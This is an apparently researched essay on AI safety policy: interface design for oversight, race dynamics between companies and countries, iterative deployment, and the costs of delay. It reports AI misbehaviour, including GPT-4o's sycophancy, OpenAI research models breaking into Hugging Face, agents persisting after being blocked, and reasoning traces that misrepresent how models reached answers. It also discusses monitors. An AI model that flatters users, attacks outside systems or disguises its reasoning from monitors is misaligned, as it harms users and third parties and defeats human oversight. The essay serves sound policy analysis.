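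The institute wrote the report for its corporate members, which helps explain why it presents human-centred design as a competitive advantage. Its authors, including Landay and Diyi Yang, also have a professional stake in the kind of research they recommend. Yang helped write the paper on coding agents. Stanford's report, the survey behind it, the position paper and the 2019 essay come from an overlapping circle of researchers, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent researchers would.

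The report's more important claim is that some harms build up with repeated use. A chatbot that praises one bad business plan does little damage, but a user whose chatbot agrees with them every day for a year may get worse at spotting bad plans. Zhao and colleagues list overreliance, loss of skill, emotional dependence and the erosion of professional judgement among these harms. Ordinary safety tests can miss them all, because a test that looks for forbidden content in single answers will pass every flattering reply. Finding these harms requires studies that follow people over time.

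### Why oversight depends on the interface

Companies rely on people to catch what models get wrong. A person who supervises an agent has to see what it is doing, understand what that will lead to, and be able to interrupt it before it does damage. If the interface doesn't allow all three, the person isn't really supervising the agent. The pilots of the 737 MAX were at the controls, but had to contend with software that their manual didn't describe. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) similarly argues that agents act with less human oversight, which leaves more room for them to misread what users want.

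Asking users for permission at every step seems to work badly. *Approval is not oversight*, a blog post by the software vendor Unless, reports that Anthropic found users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests, and that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The high approval rate proves little alone, since most requests may be harmless, but the second figure means that people let through about six in seven dangerous commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users letting the agent run for long periods without approving each step, but interrupting more often when the task is complex. An interface that helped them notice when to step in might do more good than more permission requests.

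Poor human oversight can also be a reason to rely on people less. Anthropic released its figures when it made an automatic mode the default in Claude Code, and Unless recommends limits that someone sets in advance and the system enforces. A company that draws this conclusion would spend on automated safeguards, which are closer to safety research than to interface design.

Wang and colleagues go furthest in tying safety to interfaces, treating safety failures as breakdowns in their four dimensions. An agent that deletes the wrong files shows a failure of steerability, because it should have stopped for confirmation before an irreversible step. If an agent corrupts a codebase, someone probably accepted its work without being able to check it. The researchers expect safe behaviour to follow naturally when the dimensions work well.

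That is plausible for accidents but not for misuse. A criminal's agent would be more dangerous if it understood the job perfectly, obeyed every correction, produced work that was easy to check and improved with practice. An interface also cannot reveal what a model has hidden. Zhao and colleagues note that a model's written account of its reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer, and that people trust such accounts because they sound plausible. Displaying these accounts more clearly could make supervision worse. Designers need safety researchers to find out which signals are accurate before deciding how to display them.

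### Will agents still need human interfaces?

Software is increasingly used by other software. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), written by a group working mainly at the Chinese carmaker Geely, argues that programs should offer functions for agents to call, and that screens for people will often become secondary. On this view, a company that spends heavily on human interfaces is improving something its customers will soon use less.

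The position paper on coding agents argues that people stay involved when agents write the code, but shift their effort to specifying what they want and evaluating what they get. Many of those decisions depend on taste, an organisation's habits, or facts that only one person knows. Programmers have already moved from machine-level languages to C and then to Python, and plain English may be the next step. Even the Geely group keeps human interfaces for supervision, debugging and exceptions. People may therefore use fewer screens, but the remaining ones will matter more. Anthropic's human reviewers see only a tiny fraction of what its agents do, so a confusing display could waste most of the human attention those agents get.

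The reply makes a stronger case that some interfaces will survive than that they deserve priority over everything else. Wang and colleagues also admit to a doubt about their own programme. They don't know whether data on how people correct agents will end up training agents that no longer need people. They believe human involvement is necessary in itself, for accountability and for judgement in new situations, but they offer this as an opinion.

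### Who pays for design, and whom it serves

Other critics accept that interfaces matter but see no reason to give them special priority. They think researchers should make models more capable and leave design to product teams, who want the products to sell. Plenty of evidence shows that companies already work on design. Wang and colleagues themselves praise the company behind the coding tool Cursor for studying more than 400 million daily user decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The company learned that the timing of a suggestion matters as much as its content. If good design is the competitive advantage that the Stanford report describes, companies shouldn't need anyone to push them into it.

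Wang and colleagues reply that capability research doesn't automatically produce good collaborators, and that people's habits are hard to change once a product is widely used. They point to ChatGPT, which became far easier to talk to than its predecessor GPT-3 after OpenAI trained it on people's preferences. The example supports their view that developers should consider users during training instead of adding an interface afterwards. But no rule required OpenAI to do this, so the example also supports the critics.

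Timing is a stronger reason for concern. Xu (2025) observes in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* that human factors specialists have often failed to get involved early in AI development. When they join late, the team may be able to change the interface but not the model's behavior. Studies of people are also slow and expensive, and they have the same free-rider problem as safety research. Wang and colleagues hope to save money with simulated users, but concede that current ones are too similar and too cooperative, which makes them poor substitutes for a tired reviewer who has stopped reading.

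The hardest objection for supporters of interface research is that companies may fund plenty of it for the wrong purpose. Ziems and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them. A design team that aims for satisfied, returning customers could therefore make its product worse for them. Well before chatbots became common companions, Shneiderman questioned IBM's advice that an AI system should "endear itself to the user". The position paper has the same problem, since it recommends work that uses predicted user satisfaction as a training signal, and a flattering agent might score well on that.

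Verifiability is a safer target because it measures whether users judge an answer correctly, so a user who is happy with a wrong answer lowers the score. A budget for interface research would need similar goals, such as how many faults people catch, how fast they can stop an agent, and how well they work without it six months later. Researchers can test designs against these goals in trials. A company left to choose its own measure might prefer time spent in the app, but lawmakers could make some of these goals legal requirements.

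## The argument that restraint hands the lead to rivals

A company that spends more on safety, or holds a model back until it passes a test, is at a disadvantage to competitors that do neither. If it falls behind, the most powerful models will come from companies that take less care, and its restraint may make the world more dangerous. Opponents of American AI rules make the same argument about the United States and China.

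How far a company falls behind depends on the kind of restraint it chooses. The imaginary company with 100 units of compute gave up 11 of its 64 capability units to reach a 15% safety share, and 44 when it slowed its pace. Doubling its interface research would take a single unit. Fear of rivals is therefore mainly a reason to avoid pacing and strict gates, and a poor reason to neglect interface research unless the law keeps products off the market until ordinary users have shown they can control them.

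### Careful and careless companies

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first safety policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive who had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

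The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect that month explains the change by a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back, but one that holds back alone may achieve nothing. The danger to society comes from all developers together, so a pause by one company removes only its own contribution and leaves the least careful developers to set the pace.

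Anthropic's 2023 policy had relied on the hope that evidence of one of its models crossing a danger line would persuade other companies and governments to act too. This partly worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that governments in California, New York and the European Union have started to require them. But tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a line, and the US federal government shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

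Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that nobody can currently secure a model against a determined theft attempt by the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably take help from national security agencies. Common rules would make models easier to protect. Under Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, a developer of the most capable models would have to defend them against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but wouldn't have to treat companies inside it as threats.

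Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it. Any company can reason the same way, since few think of themselves as the careless one. If every developer believes it is safer than the rest, each has a reason to stay ahead and none stops. Anthropic kept a conditional version of its promise, which applies when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. This version doesn't restrict Anthropic while its rivals race, but it gives them some reason to expect cooperation if they slow down.

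A company that is ahead can also use its head start for safety work and move on before the others catch up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI "czar" until March 2026 and still advises him, thinks the leading AI companies have plenty of room to slow down. In a September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a duopoly at the frontier and, by their own account, a widening lead. He said they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. This is a fair challenge to the claim that no company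 can slow down without losing ground to rivals, but it holds only while the next competitor is far behind. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that sides with Sacks, puts Meta's models about four months behind its rivals' best.

### The United States and China

Sacks worries much more about China. In June he warned that an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make the United States lose the AI race, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He put the American lead at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts". In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of AI models, which prompted Sacks to warn again that the United States might lose, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case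 against AI regulation* (2026).

Trump also says that unrestrained development is the key to beating China. Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that he repealed his predecessor's order on AI risks, tried to block state rules, and had six companies sign a 308-word voluntary safety pact. His officials disagree about this approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, feared AI-led attacks on banks and joined the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in pressing for more scrutiny. Some officials looked into whether Sacks, whose firm holds stakes in many AI startups, could profit from blocking regulation.

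Even people who worry about uncontrolled AI take the fear of losing to China seriously. Carlsmith thinks people discussing AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian governments, which might use a lead in AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. Democracies could lose their lead if rules bind only them, and even a treaty could give the country that is behind time to catch up. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and this is one of his reasons for opposing a full stop. He and Sacks disagree about how much of its lead the United States can give up. Based on Sacks's June estimate of that lead, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between a sixth and a quarter of it if Chinese companies kept going at full speed.

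In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that China is closing the gap, but not because America regulates AI too much. That is a good answer to anyone who blames existing rules, but stricter rules could still slow American companies down.

Sacks opposes a law that would slow AI companies down, partly because of the lost time, but he tells the two leading American companies to go ahead and slow down voluntarily. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the country would lose the same months either way. He could answer that an agency would also delay companies whose models pose no danger, and would still exist after the danger had passed. But his advice to the leaders shows that lost time can't be his whole objection to a law. Much of the rest is distrust of whoever would write and enforce the rules.

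### Who would control the brake

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules to keep out competitors. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing capture through "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to the Townhall column on capture, audit requirements could keep out competitors because audits are a fixed cost, which is harder for a startup to absorb than for a large company. If audits cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. The column favours holding companies liable for damage instead, because that cost grows with the damage a product does.

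Mistral, a French developer much smaller than the American leaders, has also resisted rules on models. In 2023 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the European Union should regulate the products people build with AI rather than the underlying models. That would spare a small developer much of the expense of complying.

Other critics want regulation but don't want Amodei to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that his company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Sacks raises a similar doubt about METR, which Amodei names as an example of an evaluator that companies should let in. Sacks calls it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A government could address this concern by choosing the evaluators itself.

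Amodei replied to the charge of capture in a post archived by The Code. He says Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give small ones an advantage. He also says fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. Exempting small companies answers the complaint about startups, but a growing company would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to challenge the leaders.

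A rule that slowed only the most advanced AI companies would help their competitors catch up, while one that slowed every company near the frontier might preserve their current ranking. Critics can fear that a rule will give away the lead or that it will protect the leaders from competition, but the same rule is unlikely to do both within one market.

Concentrated power is a larger worry than market share. Carlsmith isn't very worried about a national regulator that approves or blocks new models, because the regulator needn't control any AI itself. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them, and several manufacturers still compete. He worries more about international restraint, because no neutral body has authority over the great powers. They might merge their work into a single project, or one country might use overwhelming military force to make the rest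 comply. Either could concentrate enormous power. Carlsmith adds that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power, and that a slower one might give societies time to build checks against this.

### Why the race may be a stag hunt

Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks this framing makes the situation look harder than it may be.

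Carlsmith imagines two countries that could build superintelligence, one of them yours. You believe that the risk of human extinction is 50% if you build it first and 60% if your rival does. If neither of you rushes, the risk falls to 10%. Comparing the choices also requires a value for each outcome, which he doesn't give. Suppose a world order led by you is worth 1, one led by your rival 0.4, a shared one 0.7, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if you both rush, you are equally likely to win.

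| Your choice | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slow | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | half of 0.50 + half of 0.16 = 0.33 |

You do better by matching your rival. If it rushes, you get 0.33 by rushing and 0.16 by going slow, and if it goes slow, you get 0.63 by going slow and 0.50 by rushing. This makes the game a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which you would rush in both cases. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If your rival sees its position the same way, it is stable for you both to rush or both to go slow, because neither of you gains by changing course alone.

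With these values, going slow is the better bet if you think your rival is more than about 57% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If a country announces that its rival will certainly cheat, that rival has a good reason to rush.

The game can also favor restraint more than this. The table assumes that when both countries rush, only the winner's system can cause extinction. If either system could, and their failures were independent, humanity would survive only a fifth of the time. Rushing against a rushing rival would then be worth 0.14, less than the 0.16 from going slow, so a country would do better to go slow whatever its rival did.

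The race returns under other beliefs. If you put the risk from your own project at 30%, rushing alone is worth 0.70, more than the 0.63 from mutual restraint. If you think extra time does little for safety, so that going slow leaves the risk at 30% instead of 10%, mutual restraint is worth only 0.49. If you dislike sharing power and value a shared order at 0.5, it is worth only 0.45. In all three cases you would rush whatever your rival did, although you would still prefer an enforceable agreement to a race.

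A player who sees no danger may prefer a race even to an agreement that restrains everyone. With no risk of extinction and an 80% chance of winning, a race is worth 0.88 and mutual restraint 0.70. Trump seems close to this view, having told a conference in September that "the robots will not be taking over". A government that thinks it has nothing to fear will not accept a treaty, however it is designed. Convincing evidence of danger might change its mind, so safety research that measures risk could change how countries behave even before it makes any model safer.

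Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply similar reasoning to the United States and China in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They call the contest a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and argue that the power that would make superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race extremely dangerous.

### What more competitors do to the race

With more than two companies, cooperation can fail even when each one is likely to hold back. Suppose a company has six rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, and a single defector is enough to start the race. The chance that all six hold back is only about 53%, below the 57% needed to make going slow worthwhile in the example.

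Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The model uses "enmity" for how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, and at 1, it minds a rival's safe AI as much as a disaster.

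When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If the leader took more care than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader raises its safety level to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%.

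The model's main result is that more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. If a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how many precautions it must drop to win.

That doesn't make secrecy a good policy. The teams in the model choose once and can't negotiate or inspect each other, whereas the players in a stag hunt need to know whether the others are keeping to an agreement. Inspections could help to stop a race by showing who is holding back, even if rankings of who is ahead may feed it.

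### The employees' letter

If restraint by one company or country hands the lead to another, both sides of the argument have a reason to want restraint that covers everyone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement along these lines called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but did not call for a slowdown now.

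Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. But according to early counts reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, only 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

The signatories also wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but prefers a planned attempt to a panicked one. In the signatories' comments, saved by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated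 slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms themselves, and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation at once.

Some endorsers shared the critics' fears. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposes regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI, and he wanted time to devise better ones. Dylan Moore of OpenAI insisted that the United States keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Grace Atwood of Anthropic had in mind something closer to a safety share, in which the industry would redirect effort towards safety research without slowing research and development.

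People who want much stronger measures found the statement timid. Nate Soares, who favours a ban on superintelligence, called it "softpedaling" and objected that it presents AI as a benefit that needs some extra care. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought fewer prominent people would have signed a blunter version.

The signatures may matter more than the wording. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies can all see that the others want to slow down too. This is true in a stag hunt, where each player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who sponsored three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent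 a catastrophe.

Within one country, the government can provide much of the trust that rival companies lack. In the United States, it would also have to settle how far antitrust law lets competitors agree to slow down. Agreement between countries is harder. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join one, while Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement could start with just the United States and China.

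Carlsmith argues that enforcing an agreement could expose technical secrets even if both governments were sincere. Before either could build a more powerful model, it would have to show an international body that its plans were safe, and the evidence might include its most valuable secrets. If some inspectors worked for the other side, those secrets would leak, perhaps into a hidden project. A complete halt would avoid this because there would be no new plans to approve, but it would also leave no way to resume development once researchers had made it safe. The problem is worst for the leading country, which might have to give up its technical advantage to make the agreement work.

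## The argument that safety is learned by building and releasing

Some AI developers would have doubts about holding back even if every rival did. They think people learn to make AI safe largely by building powerful models and watching them in use, so a company that stops building them loses its main way of learning. They also argue that delay harms people, because better AI might cure diseases and relieve poverty.

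### Why safety researchers want the newest models

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained why a company that fears powerful AI would build it. Some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers couldn't study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and small models do this too badly to give useful results. Researchers also need to test whether their methods still work as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

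Anthropic admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off, since research done for safety could also speed up the development of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began releasing Claude once publicly available models had come closer to its capabilities.

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority" in the years before AI could do any job that people do remotely, subject to safety rules that might be very demanding. He argued that a company that ran short of compute or missed a major technical change would lose most of its chance to contribute. He also hoped that a developer that was demonstrably safe and stayed near the frontier would prove to others that they could do both. These were his own views, and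 he said most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found *Core views* unpersuasive because it didn't discuss incentives. He objected that Anthropic's founders, investors and staff would all be under pressure to go faster, and that the company hadn't explained why it would resist. Later events partly support his objection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which had developed from a plan announced in *Core views*.

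Anthropic was at least partly right, though, that safety research needs capable models. Several of the failures that worried developers in 2026 involved agents that worked for days and kept trying after something blocked them, behaviour that nobody could have studied in the chatbots of 2023.

But researchers who need a powerful model to study could spend a year on the present one without their company training a more powerful one. Amodei's own case for slowing down assumes that today's models are worth studying. Researchers also don't have to work for the company that built the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. If they get it, they can do some of this research without building anything.

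Being at the frontier hasn't given Anthropic's researchers enough time either. In a 2025 post on the company's Alignment Science Blog, they wrote that they would like to understand models well enough to be confident that one that appears aligned really is. They thought they were unlikely to get there in time, partly because the industry is so competitive and regulation so sparse.

In *Core views*, Anthropic also concedes that if AI safety is practically unsolvable, the world might look just as it would if the problem were easy, until someone builds a very powerful system. In that case, years of experience with well-behaved models would be falsely reassuring.

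### What OpenAI learned from a flattering chatbot

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases models in steps, watches what happens, and uses what it learns to make the next model safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company describes safety as a science that requires lessons from real use as well as from theory and laboratory tests. In a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it also claims that the public benefits, because people can get used to AI gradually if it improves in small steps.

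An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, tested this argument. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode also describes the model endorsing harmful ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI published a fuller review a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, it scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. The update also included several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have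 weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it. Managers gave more weight to the test results and users' reactions than to the expert testers' unease and launched the new version, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

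OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

A supporter of iterative deployment can fairly say that a weekend of public use exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed. But the testers had noticed something before the launch, and OpenAI could have investigated their complaint without involving the public. The small trial missed the fault because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, as later experiments confirmed. A trial that measured whether users made worse decisions might have caught the problem.

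The flattery was also blatant, which made it quick to spot. Two days of monitoring would have missed harm that builds up over months. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so users had no particular reason to look for it.

### Harm before release

Learning from release works only if the serious harm doesn't happen first. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release, so a safety check that applied only to public release would have made no difference.

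OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make them more than a hundred times less prone to attack the systems around them. Its automated monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running during the tests either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Members of one internal team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance of those signs.

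This partly supports iterative deployment, since the models OpenAI sold were better protected than those it kept internal. Serving the public seems to have pushed the company to build safeguards that it then neglected to use in its own laboratory. But it would be odd to count the break-in as a success for learning by doing, because it compromised another company's systems and OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training.

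OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a less damaging example from the same summer. A few staff had tried a model built for very long tasks, and it misbehaved in ways the company hadn't tested for. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it before restoring access for some of them. This is how iterative deployment is supposed to work, and the fix included a better interface. On the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators were linking the company's own models to the Hugging Face break-in.

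Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought the incident showed that no single company could solve AI safety by working in secret. In a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he called for open collaboration and access to AI for everyone who defends computer systems. Openness is also good for his company's business, because it hosts openly shared models. It is hard to give all defenders access without giving attackers the same tools.

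Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for learning from use in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. That would leave time to find and fix problems. They think the safety of an AI system depends heavily on where and how people use it, which a developer can't fully test in advance. So they argue that society should put resilience first, by strengthening its defences and its ability to recover, rather than try to keep powerful models in a few hands.

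Hugging Face was fairly resilient. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the economic damage was minimal. But slow adoption by customers doesn't slow a model inside the company developing it. Resilience also helps only if the damage is small enough to recover from, and people who fear that AI could permanently escape human control don't accept that it will be.

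### Deaths from delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 5.2 million a month. Nick Bostrom starts from the daily figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the analysis that Carlsmith used in his argument about delay. Only the deaths that better AI would have prevented should count against delay. If a future system could prevent one death in a hundred, for example, postponing it by a month would result in about 52,000 preventable deaths.

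Even that assumes that delaying the model by a month delays the cures by a month. Bostrom himself doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach patients around the world. The argument is therefore much weaker for the next chatbot than for a system that could transform medicine.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to develop superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which the player is healthy and has no reason to pull the trigger.

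His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, superintelligence keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of that disaster, launching gives people longer lives on average if

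(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This figure applies to a choice between building superintelligence and never building it, which few companies or governments face. Most proposals for putting safety first would delay superintelligence by months or years. Bostrom's second model deals with such delays. It assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a certain percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes at a rate of 2.5% a year. The yearly fall is relative, so a 10% fall would take a 20% risk to 18%. Some of his results for the best length of delay are below, taken from the version with tables on GreaterWrong.

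| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The entry for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year shows how this works. A year of research removes about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so the expected loss is also about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best wait is short, and the risk of killing everyone is still almost 19% when it ends.

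The table also implies that someone who thinks safety research achieves nothing should want to launch immediately, even at a risk of 80%, because waiting would only add deaths. The optimal wait is longest when the risk is large and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

Changing some of Bostrom's assumptions can reverse these conclusions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in the first calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. If it added four, the limit would be about 9%. The results also change for people who care less about the distant future than about the next few decades. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually, it's best never to launch if the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it. If research reduces the risk by 1% a year, the best wait is 29 years. A breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence would also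 justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

The paper's most important assumption is that only people alive today count. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. The paper shows what follows from counting only existing people, but in what appears to be his reply to a reader on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct approach.

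The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient consents to an operation on their own body, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who hadn't consented. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour going faster. But a healthy 20-year-old could reasonably prefer to wait, and so could a 70-year-old who cares about a grandchild.

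### Build fast, then pause?

Bostrom's more detailed model combines the case for speed with the case for studying powerful AI systems. He assumes that safety research will progress moderately until superintelligence is available, then very quickly for a few weeks or months, because researchers will have the real system to examine. Progress stays fast for about another year and then slows. On these assumptions, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

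The burst of progress is a reasonable guess. It is harder to believe that companies that had raced each other to superintelligence would then stop at the most profitable moment. Bostrom thinks a pause at that stage may be more open to deliberate choice than the earlier speed of development, which competition largely determines. The Hugging Face incident also made clear that the safety of a pause before deployment depends on the laboratory's security.

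He also warns that a badly managed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security might push development into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends, giving people no chance to get used to intermediate systems.

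### Limited release

A company can also release a model to selected users before, or instead of, offering it to everyone. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon in October. A limited release lets the company observe the model in real work while exposing fewer people to its faults. It can also give security teams access before attackers. According to Axios, OpenAI argues that models with strong hacking skills can help these teams find weaknesses first. But someone has to choose which teams get access, and the rest must face the same attackers without the model's help, which is part of Delangue's complaint.

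How much a company learns from a release depends partly on how many conversations it observes. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of every 100,000. A trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, and the company would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If 500 million people then each had one conversation a week, the fault would occur about 5,000 times a week. A limited release therefore usually catches common failures but often misses rare ones, unless the company deliberately searches for them.

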